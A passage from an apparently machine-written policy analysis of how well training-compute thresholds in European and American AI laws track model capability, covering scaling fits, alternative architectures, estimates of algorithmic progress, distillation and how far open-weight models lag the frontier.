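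where s is the score, adjusted for guessing. The period term means that β compares models of roughly the same age. Its value was 0.79, so a tenfold increase in compute would raise a score of 40% to about 60%.

Training compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores. The whole formula accounted for 53%, and differences between individual models accounted for the rest. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute accounted for 45%. But the gain from a tenfold increase in compute was much smaller for the larger half of these models (0.47) than for the smaller half (1.10), and the larger models are closer to the legal thresholds.

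Mertens and colleagues ranked the major developers' models by efficiency, after adjusting for release period and developer. A model at the 10th percentile needed 41 times as much training compute as one at the 90th percentile to reach the same capability. An efficient model trained with 2.4 × 10^24 operations could therefore match an inefficient one trained with 10^26, but only the inefficient model would be above the European and American thresholds.

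Part of this spread comes from fine-tuning, because many of the 809 entries in the sample are fine-tuned versions of the same base models, with almost the same compute but different scores. Errors in the compute estimates add to the spread. The sample leaves out reasoning models because the extra compute they use when answering would distort the comparison.

Mertens and colleagues also report that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. That figure covers the scores of the best models, Llama 2 70B at the start of the sample and GPT-4.5 at the end, while the 32% covers differences among all models. The compute figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 operations, is an outside estimate and nearly nine times the largest on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. Even if the true figure were a tenth of the estimate, more compute would still account for most of the improvement. The largest gains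 at the frontier therefore came from scale, but compute is not a precise way to rank models from the same year.

Some pairs of models from 2024 also scored about the same despite very different amounts of training compute. In a table from Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V2 and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B both scored 42% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. DeepSeek-V2 took about 10^24 operations to train and Nemotron took 1.8 × 10^25, or 18 times as many. On hard competition maths, DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 46% after 1.8 × 10^24 operations, and Llama 3.1-405B scored 45% after 3.8 × 10^25. The European threshold falls between the two models in each pair. Overall, GPQA scores still rose about 12 points for each tenfold increase in training compute above 10^24 operations.

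Some low benchmark scores are poor measures of ability. Yi-1.5-34B got 6% on GPQA, far below the 25% expected from guessing, while Llama 3-8B got 30% with almost the same training compute. Epoch AI attributes results below chance to models misunderstanding the required answer format.

### Compute as a ceiling

Missing a dangerous model is far worse than testing a harmless one, so the highest scores that models can reach with a given amount of compute matter, and an average does not show them.

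In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026 to estimate a ceiling on scores for each of six benchmarks. They defined the ceiling as a curve that 98% of models at a given pre-training compute should fall below. At 10^24 operations, the estimated ceiling on MMLU-Pro was 56%. Curves fitted to older models held for newer ones on four of the six benchmarks, where the share of newer models under the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%.

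For models with 13 billion parameters, the ceiling on competition maths scores kept rising, from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, while the ceiling on MMLU-Pro rose only from 15% to 52%. (These figures are for a given model size, not a given amount of compute.) So a compute threshold guards better against abilities that depend on broad knowledge than against those that later training can improve. Dangerous abilities have to be classified case by case, and biological weapons or cyberattacks may well require both broad knowledge and skills that later training can improve.

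Distillation lets a model perform better than its own training compute would predict. Google distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Epoch AI notes that Flash implicitly includes Pro's training compute. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models when they estimated the effect of compute, but regulators have to deal with them. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training among the sources of capability that compute rules often miss.

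### Departures from the standard design

The evidence so far comes mostly from transformers, the standard architecture for language models. In the equation capability = k × ln(C) + b, where C is training compute, a new architecture could change b, which would multiply the compute needed for any given capability by a constant factor, such as one fifth. It could instead change k, so that its advantage grows or shrinks with scale. Or it could improve performance on one kind of task without changing general capability. A fair comparison of language models uses the same training data for each, because *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that loss (a model's error in predicting text) then tracks capability even when the architecture changes.

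**Mixture-of-experts models** contain many alternative blocks of weights, or experts, and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its pre-training compute was about

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

which is a third of the European threshold. Counting all its parameters would give 6 × 10^25, well above it.

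This design lets developers get more capability from the same training compute. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer reported in *Switch Transformers* (2021) that it made pre-training up to seven times faster with the same computing resources. Both DeepSeek models in the pairs above use it and neither of their rivals does, although better data and later training may also explain much of the 18-fold and 21-fold gaps. Researchers have disagreed about how the advantage changes with model size. Clark and colleagues found in 2022 that it shrinks as models get larger, while later work led by Krajewski found that it grows if developers also adjust the size of the experts and the length of training.

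**State-space models** replace attention, the part of a transformer that compares each token with all the earlier ones, with a running summary of fixed size. Hybrids keep a few attention layers and use state-space layers elsewhere. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia compared 8-billion-parameter versions of these designs trained on the same data. The pure state-space models did well on many tasks but fell behind on those that required copying from the text or learning from examples in it. The hybrid beat the transformer on all twelve standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. That suggests a modest shift of the scaling curve, but a comparison at one model size cannot show whether the slope changes.

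Hybrids also save attention operations that the short formula, 6 × N × D, leaves out. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues estimate that attention takes about 3 × layers × width × sequence length operations per token in training. In a model with 10^11 parameters, 100 layers and an attention width of 10,000, this adds 1% to the usual 6 × N when sequences are 2,000 tokens long. At a million tokens, it is five times 6 × N. A developer that trained on very long sequences and reported only 6 × N × D would greatly understate its compute.

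**Diffusion language models** start from a text with many tokens hidden and fill in several at once, which makes them faster to run but less efficient to train than standard models. An earlier, widely cited estimate put the gap at 16-fold. Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models to measure it and found that a basic diffusion model needed 12.8 times the compute of a standard model to reach the same loss. Newer versions, which work through the text in blocks, needed 7.8 times as much with blocks of 32 tokens and 3.0 times as much with blocks of four.

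The exponents were nearly the same as for standard models (−0.0624 against −0.0618 for the newer version with 32-token blocks), so diffusion models need more compute for the same performance, but the slope of the curve hardly changes. If the gap persisted at much larger scales, a diffusion model of that kind trained with 10^26 operations would be about as capable as a standard one trained with 1.3 × 10^25. The American threshold would then cover the diffusion model but miss some more capable standard models. This is a long extrapolation, however, because the largest models in the comparison used only 3 × 10^20 operations.

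**Very small recursive models** apply the same few weights to a problem repeatedly to improve their answer. Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) describes one with 7 million parameters that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. That was better than many large language models of the time. But the model had trained on puzzles of this kind and cannot hold a conversation or write code, so its score is little evidence of how training compute relates to general capability. Estimates of its compute also have to count each repetition, because a model that applies its weights 20 times to each input does about 20 times the work its parameter count suggests.

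**Biological models** have their own curve relating compute to capability, because language benchmarks do not measure what they do. The Arc Institute's Evo 2 (2025) has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, using about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, so the model performed poorly on such viruses. Including those genomes would hardly change the operation count but could change the risk considerably, so for this kind of model the training data is a better guide to danger than compute.

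### When an operation is hard to define

Researchers count operations in different ways, even on ordinary chips, although these comparisons assume they all use the same method. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that do research on language models, counts the large matrix calculations and attention but leaves out weight updates and several smaller steps. Wang and colleagues rejected the 6 × N rule for their comparison because it ignores attention, whose share of the work varies between designs. Some of their diffusion models also process a clean and a masked copy of each text, which roughly doubles the work per token.

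A developer can avoid such choices by estimating compute from the hardware instead, but it is easy to misjudge what share of their peak speed the chips achieve. *Thomson* (2026) applied this method to a model trained with about 4.6 × 10^23 operations and found that assuming 30% of peak speed throughout would have given less than half that total.

Peak speed also depends on the precision of the numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit ones. Under the laws, an 8-bit multiplication counts the same as a more precise 16-bit one.

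The definition gives no clear count for some experimental hardware. An analogue chip can store weights as electrical conductances in a grid of wires. When voltages are applied to the rows, the currents leaving the columns give the results of the multiplications and additions, without any digital arithmetic. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 does in one step what would take a digital chip about 2 million operations. Training that would need 10^26 digital operations would total only 5 × 10^19 if each step counted as one operation. A developer might even argue that the total is zero, because the American laws refer to "integer or floating-point operations" and the grid performs neither kind.

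A law could instead count the operations that a digital chip would need for the same calculation. This works for the analogue grid but is ambiguous for neuromorphic chips, whose artificial neurons send a pulse only when their input is strong enough. If 2% of the connections are active at a time, a training run that counts as 10^26 operations when all connections are included would count as 2 × 10^24 when only the active ones are.

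Simulating a quantum computer can take a very large number of digital operations. A single step on a machine with 50 quantum bits can require updating 2^50 numbers, or about 10^15 operations. Around 10^11 such steps would pass the American threshold, even if the resulting model could do nothing useful.

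## How fast better algorithms cut the compute a given capability needs

The number of operations needed for a given capability keeps falling as developers find better architectures, data and training methods. Published estimates of this fall range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A capability that now takes 10^26 operations would drop below the European threshold in about two years at the lowest estimate and seven months at the highest.

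### Effective compute and the erosion formula

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If methods have become four times as efficient since then, a run of 10^25 operations has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25, the number of operations needed to achieve the same result on that date. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates the yearly growth in effective compute by multiplying three growth factors: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. The product is about 11, which the paper rounds down to 10.

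The legal thresholds count only the operations performed, so they don't account for better algorithms. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that once took C₀ operations takes C₀ / g^t after t years. This is the same formula as for a treaty ceiling. The table applies it to a capability that first took 10^26 operations.

| Yearly cut (g) | Halving time | Needed after one year | Needed after three years | Time to fall below 10^25 |
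|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 10^25 | 10^23 | 1 year |
| 60 | 2 months | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

The formula also gives the margin a threshold needs between reviews. To keep covering a capability until the next review, the threshold must start below the compute the capability needs today, by a factor of g if reviews are yearly and g² if they are every two years. At g = 10, a capability that takes 10^26 today requires a threshold of 10^25 with yearly reviews, or 10^24 with reviews every two years, the longest interval the FRONTIER Act would allow.

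### Why the estimates differ so much

The usual baseline comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and held fixed how well a model predicts text in standard test collections, such as Wikipedia articles. They took the scaling law that relates loss to parameters (N) and training tokens (D), and assumed that better methods make both go further each year:

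N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ a reference year. Fitting a and b to the data gives the rate of progress. Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, the two gains multiply, so the combined yearly gain is g = e^(a + b). The compute needed halved every 8.4 months, a yearly gain of 2.7 times, usually rounded to 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relies on this study when it puts the yearly gain at roughly 2 to 6 times.

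The study covers only pre-training, not fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

Two other estimates are close to 3, but the one based on prices is weak support for a figure about training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* sets the 2024 result beside a guess of about 4 by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and an estimate of about 3 from the falling price of using open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) takes the price figure as a sign that efficiency in training and in use improves at the same rate. However, a developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller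 one on much more text, so the price can fall while training compute stays the same or rises.

The estimate of 60 comes from *Catch-Up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025), which uses models released between 2023 and 2025. Scher measured capability by a model's score on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen score levels, he took the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to their compute and release dates. The slope of the line gives the yearly cut in compute.

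The slopes ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. Their median was 16, and an average weighted toward the levels Scher trusted most was about 60. The 30,000-fold slope clearly overstates algorithmic progress, because that line starts with Grok 3, which had an unusually large training run, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less compute. A critic suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B were inflating the results. Without them the weighted average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, so the median is the safer number. The critic forecast a 13-fold fall in the compute needed over the following year, not far from Scher's forecast of 20-fold.

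Scher's method is also biased towards finding fast progress in other ways. Developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, and reasoning models score higher partly because they use more compute when answering. In one of his own checks, Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold cut in a year. But the newer model wrote much longer answers and cost more to run, so part of the computation had moved from training to use.

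In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho reviews these and other studies and estimates about 10 for all training, including the stages after pre-training. Ho gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The estimate is a judgement, and Ho calls the evidence behind it shoddy.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, one of the studies in the review, estimated g at 6 using the equation capability = k × ln(C) + b. Better methods raise b, but how much compute they save depends heavily on k, the gain from more compute. If b rises by 0.3 a year, for example, the compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.3/k), which is about 6 if k is 0.168 and about 12 if k is 0.12. The study estimated k from only twelve models, so its figure for g is fragile.

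### Reaching a capability first and copying it later

Much of the gap between 3 and 60 comes from mixing two kinds of progress. Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly other models reach a capability with less compute after one model has reached it. Progress at the frontier is how much better methods improve the most capable models for a given amount of compute. This is harder to measure because it requires knowing what older methods would have achieved with the amounts of compute used today.

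Developers who are catching up have several advantages over the first to reach a capability. They know that the capability is possible, and the methods behind it have often leaked or been published. They can also use the first model to produce training data. DistilBERT, an early model trained by distillation, which means learning to imitate a larger "teacher" model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Distillation does not help developers surpass the best existing model in the same way, so fast copying is little evidence that new capabilities will arrive with less compute.

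Mertens and colleagues found a similar split in their 809 models. Among major developers, the training compute needed for a low score on the MMLU-Pro test fell 50-fold in about two years, or roughly 7-fold a year. When small developers are included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. But the methods shared by all developers improved only 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. In the same data, the compute used to train the top-scoring models grew almost 5,000-fold. New capabilities in that period therefore came mostly from larger training runs. The data end in March 2025, before the Claude models that, according to Sam McCandlish, advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations.

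The frontier rate affects whether the first model with a dangerous ability will be above the threshold, while the catch-up rate determines how long later models that copy the ability will stay above it. Suppose the first such model takes 5 × 10^26 operations to train. If catch-up cuts the compute needed 16-fold a year, a developer can copy the ability below the American threshold after about seven months. At 3-fold a year, it takes about eighteen months.

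### Gains that depend on scale

The formula C₀ / g^t assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in every run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the proportion saved by the most important historical changes varied from run to run.

They began by changing one component of a small transformer at a time and measuring how much compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted 21.7-fold gain, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main language-model design before the transformer. That is far less than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues inferred for 2012 to 2023.

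Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTMs needed 8 times as much compute as the transformers to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model of 2023, and estimated that switching to transformers cut the compute needed at that scale 352-fold. A better balance between parameters and training text cut it another 3.7-fold, and all the other changes they included cut it a further 2.6-fold. The total reduction is about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

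An advantage grows in this way when the new method has a steeper scaling curve. Suppose the loss above its floor falls as C^(−p) with the old method and as C^(−q) with the new one, where q is larger than p. Then the saving at compute C is

f(C) = constant × C^(q/p − 1)

If q is 1.3 times p, the saving doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If such a method saves nothing at 10^22 operations, a capability that used to take 10^26 now takes 1.2 × 10^25, an 8-fold cut, while one that used to take 10^23 now takes 5.9 × 10^22, less than a 2-fold cut.

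So a single invention can erode a threshold of 10^26 much faster than one of 10^23, and no single g describes both. A small developer also gains less from the invention than a large one. At around 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain from algorithms at perhaps 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware over a decade. But they measured how well models trained from scratch predict text. A small developer that gains little from a new architecture may still gain much by training on a stronger model's outputs, which could help explain the 8,000-fold fall in Mertens and colleagues' data.

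The measured rate also depends on which method is used as the baseline. Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design appear to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but only because developers keep training larger ones. The same models have a constant 2-fold advantage over ordinary transformers, with no yearly progress. A regulator estimating how much a threshold has weakened should compare new methods with those in use when the law was passed, at the amount of compute the threshold sets.

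These results depend on extrapolating about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM experiments. Researchers have also spent far less effort on tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, so the gap between the two could be smaller than it looks. The study stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

### Architecture, data and later training

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the effect of better data from that of better model design. They trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, with recipes ranging from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, the newest data cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

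Using both together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 44-fold. As in Gundlach and colleagues' tests, multiplying gains measured separately overstates what a developer gets from using all the improvements together.

The estimate of 1.57 is well below the other estimates of g. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would take about five years to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. Patel and Han give reasons to expect faster gains at the frontier, since many changes to model design pay off only at large scale or make very large runs possible. But filtering the data probably helps large models less than small ones, because large models can train on more mediocre text without harm. The relative contributions of data and design could therefore be quite different at 10^26 operations.

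Progress in training after pre-training is the least measured. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first reasoning models made a one-time gain equivalent to a 10-fold increase in pre-training compute, though they also use more compute when run. Anthropic once informally estimated progress after pre-training at 3-fold a year, without explaining the figure. Multiplying that by the 3-fold rate for pre-training would give 9-fold a year, close to Ho's best guess. Outsiders can't check these estimates because developers publish too little about the compute they use in these later stages.

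### What one abrupt gain would do

Assuming a steady g is also misleading if progress comes in jumps. Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture. They estimate that the transformer already cut the compute needed by a factor of about 77 at the scale of 2017 models, so a new architecture that cuts it by a factor of 100 is plausible.

Suppose a laboratory started using such an architecture in February 2027. A capability that took 10^26 operations in January would then take 10^24, a tenth of the European threshold. At g = 3, the same reduction would have taken more than four years. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, could finish the training run in three days. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the run would cost about $700,000.

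California's Department of Technology would next have to make recommendations by January 1, 2028. If the legislature passed a new threshold that year and it took effect in January 2029, the old one would have remained in force for almost two years after the breakthrough. The European Commission could act sooner, by designating individual models or changing the threshold. But as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, the AI Act has no formula that adjusts the threshold automatically, so someone would first have to notice the problem.

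Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would cover the new models again, but it would also cover every model of an older design trained with between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, most of them no more dangerous than before. A law could instead multiply the operations used with the new architecture by 100, which amounts to a threshold in effective compute. The regulator would then have to know which architecture a developer was using and measure its advantage at the relevant scale. Developers have good commercial reasons to keep both the architecture and its advantage secret.

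In practice the jump would probably be less sudden. A method whose advantage grows with scale can look unremarkable in small tests, and developers need time to learn how to train it well. The delay would give regulators some time, but the early signs would be easy to miss. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that a new and dramatically more efficient way of building AI could make training thresholds obsolete.

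### Whether AI-run research raises g

AI systems now do part of the research that makes training more efficient. The best evidence on whether this speeds up progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. When models from all developers were included, scores had risen 1.4 times as fast.

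*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached these conclusions.

METR measured how fast capability grows, not how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, but a rough calculation shows what its figures could mean for g. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, its yearly growth is proportional to ln(growth in training compute) + ln(g). Suppose that training compute grows 4.6-fold every year and that g used to be 3. If capability then grows 1.4 times as fast as before, g rises to about 9, and if it grows 1.9 times as fast, g rises to about 32. A moderate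 acceleration in capability can therefore mean a very large increase in g, although this calculation attributes the whole speed-up to more efficient training, and some of it may come from models using more compute when they run.

A shortage of compute may limit the acceleration. Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and confirm. AI researchers that can try thousands of ideas would still need large runs to learn which ones work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that even an excellent new algorithm may improve capabilities little until a developer has enough training compute to exploit it. In the extreme case it describes, the available compute limits capability however good the algorithm is. Better algorithms would then let larger models do more, but would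 no longer reduce the compute needed for a capability once existing algorithms made full use of that compute.

Improving training data may be easier to automate. Patel and Han relay AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that many past improvements in training data are the kind that automated researchers could find by filtering text in different ways and testing the resulting models. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a lack of data would slow such a feedback loop but not stop it from accelerating.

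Ho expects compute to be a strong constraint, but gives roughly a 15% chance that fully automated AI research would improve efficiency by five orders of magnitude in a single year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations at the start of the year would take 10^21 at the end.

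## Whether the most dangerous models will still come from the largest training runs

Better training methods let small developers copy last year's best model, but they also let large developers build a better model than any before. A compute threshold could therefore still cover the first models to pose each new danger, even as models below it come to pose older dangers. This would work only if the leading developers stay ahead by using larger training runs.

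### Wider access and higher peak performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that the largest developers will usually meet new dangers first. They combine cheaper hardware and better algorithms into one measure, the performance a developer gets for the money it spends on training compute. Improvements in this measure have two effects:

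- The **access effect** makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
- The **performance effect** lets every developer get more from the same budget, which raises the best performance anyone can reach.

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^27 operations to produce with today's methods. A leading laboratory can afford 10^26 operations, a smaller company 10^24 and an individual 10^21, and each budget goes four times as far every year. The laboratory can produce the ability after 1.7 years, the company after 5 and the individual after 10. By the time the company can do so, the laboratory can do what would take 10^29 operations with today's methods.

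This example keeps budgets fixed, but the leaders have also increased their spending much faster than others and keep their best methods secret, both of which widen their lead.

Pilz and colleagues acknowledge some exceptions besides specialised biological models. Leaders lose their advantage when performance reaches a ceiling, as it did when programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. And the first developer to build a dangerous model may not be the first to notice the danger, which sometimes emerges only after release.

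### Diminishing returns to scale

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' advantage will eventually shrink to almost nothing. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Both train on the same kind of text, and both benefit equally as hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold. A model's loss depends on its effective compute, C:

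L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

At the start, $1,000 buys about 10^20 operations. The small developer's effective compute then grows about 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. The table shows the formula's results for these figures.

| Years from the start | Leader's spending relative to the small developer's | Leader's advantage in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 |
| 3 | 46 times | 0.20 |
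| 5 | 580 times | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion times | 0.01 |

The advantage peaks after a little over three years and then falls, because both models are approaching the floor of 1.7. The timing depends on the exponent, and with an older estimate of 0.057, the peak comes after about ten years. The last row is only a mathematical limit, since the leader would be spending over $100 trillion.

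However, a small difference in loss can mean a long delay. In this model, the small developer needs 9.7 years to reach the loss that the leader reached in five, and 19 years to reach what the leader reached in ten. If a dangerous ability appears at a particular loss, the leader still develops it first, and its head start grows over time. The two papers therefore agree that the leader stays ahead but disagree about how much its lead matters.

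The result also depends on models learning to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning or for training on a model's own output, which can teach skills the text does not contain. They also found no clear support for it in data on fixed-size models, whose gap to the leading models seemed constant or growing.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, shows that the answer depends on how one measures capability. The gap must eventually close on any measure with a maximum, such as a test score out of 100, but it can persist on measures without one, such as the length of task a model can complete.

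Suppose one model makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps and another on 0.01%, and that any mistake ruins the task. On a ten-step task, their success rates are almost the same, at 99% and 99.9%. But the first model has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 690 steps, while the second has the same chance of completing one of about 6,900 steps.

Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, further improvement may add little to that danger, and developers with small budgets will eventually be able to build a model that can do the same. Other dangers, such as how many targets a model can attack or how well it adapts to active defenders, have no obvious maximum, so leading developers could keep a lasting advantage in those.

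### How distillation transfers capability

The access effect describes developers who train their own models from scratch. Distillation is a shortcut in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of an existing "teacher" model. In its classic form, the student is smaller and learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. These contain more information than the text alone because they also show which other words would have been reasonable. A developer without access to the probabilities can train the student on the teacher's written answers instead, including its worked solutions. Either way, the student skips most of the trial and error through which the teacher learned to produce good answers.

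Suppose a teacher with 5 × 10^11 active parameters took 10^26 operations to train. Another developer downloads a public model with 3 × 10^10 active parameters, trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, and fine-tunes it on 10^10 tokens of the teacher's answers. The fine-tuning takes

6 × 3 × 10^10 × 10^10 = 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP

and writing the answers takes the teacher about 10^22. Even if the law counts both, the student's total rises by less than half a percent and stays below every current threshold. The teacher's own 10^26 operations, which produced the ability, do not appear in the student's total.

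DeepSeek did something similar in January 2025, when it trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers from its reasoning model R1. In Epoch AI's data, the distilled model scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, while Qwen's own version had scored 47% four months earlier. The distilled model scored higher partly because it reasons longer before it answers.

In distillation, a "student" model is trained on a "teacher" model's outputs and can learn from them only what they contain. In July 2026, the American and British governments' AI testing institutes found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was well behind the latest leading models at hacking (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). US science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder reported that the weak results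 lend some support to the accusation. Kimi K3 may have done poorly because a teacher that refuses to write attack code gives the student none to copy, but this is speculative, and a developer can also add hacking skills through its own later training.

Z.ai, another Chinese company, appears to have done so. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". In August, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)).

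### How far open and small models lag behind

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. The leading models are closed, meaning that users can reach them only through the developer's service. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the results of the UK AI Security Institute's tests of hacking skills, which used 70 short tasks and simulated attacks against computer networks.

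| Models behind the leaders | Ability | Period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | General | To October 2025 | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight | Hacking | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Open-weight | Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
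| Small enough for one gaming graphics card | General | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months | Epoch AI |

These figures suggest a lag of less than a year, with no clear trend. The true lag may be longer, because developers of small open models often tune them to particular benchmarks, and because a laboratory may have a model for months before releasing it. It could also be shorter, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

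The lag also depends on the task. In one simulated network attack, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, according to TechInformed. Long attacks test whether a model can keep going without a serious mistake, and the leading models can stay ahead on that kind of measure.

Short lags do not confirm the "meek models" argument, because the companies behind the best open models are not spending a fixed $1,000 and can learn from the leaders' published methods and outputs. But Epoch AI's estimates show that these companies do catch up with much less training compute.

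| Model | Released | Weights | Estimated training compute | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Epoch AI calls its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and the margins of error on all four scores overlap. Still, Kimi K2.5 roughly matched Grok 4 about six months later with around a ninetieth of the compute. Both open models are below the European and American thresholds.

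### The biggest spender may not have the biggest training run

Pilz and colleagues' argument is about the developers that invest most in compute, but the legal thresholds are based on the number of operations used to make one model. A company can lead in total compute without putting most of it into a single model.

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released six months earlier. OpenAI has published neither figure, but the uncertain estimate of 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5 is about 60 times Epoch AI's estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. Even if the GPT-4.5 estimate were ten times too high, that model would still have used about six times as much compute as GPT-5. GPT-4.5 therefore probably did use more, though the 60-fold ratio is unreliable.

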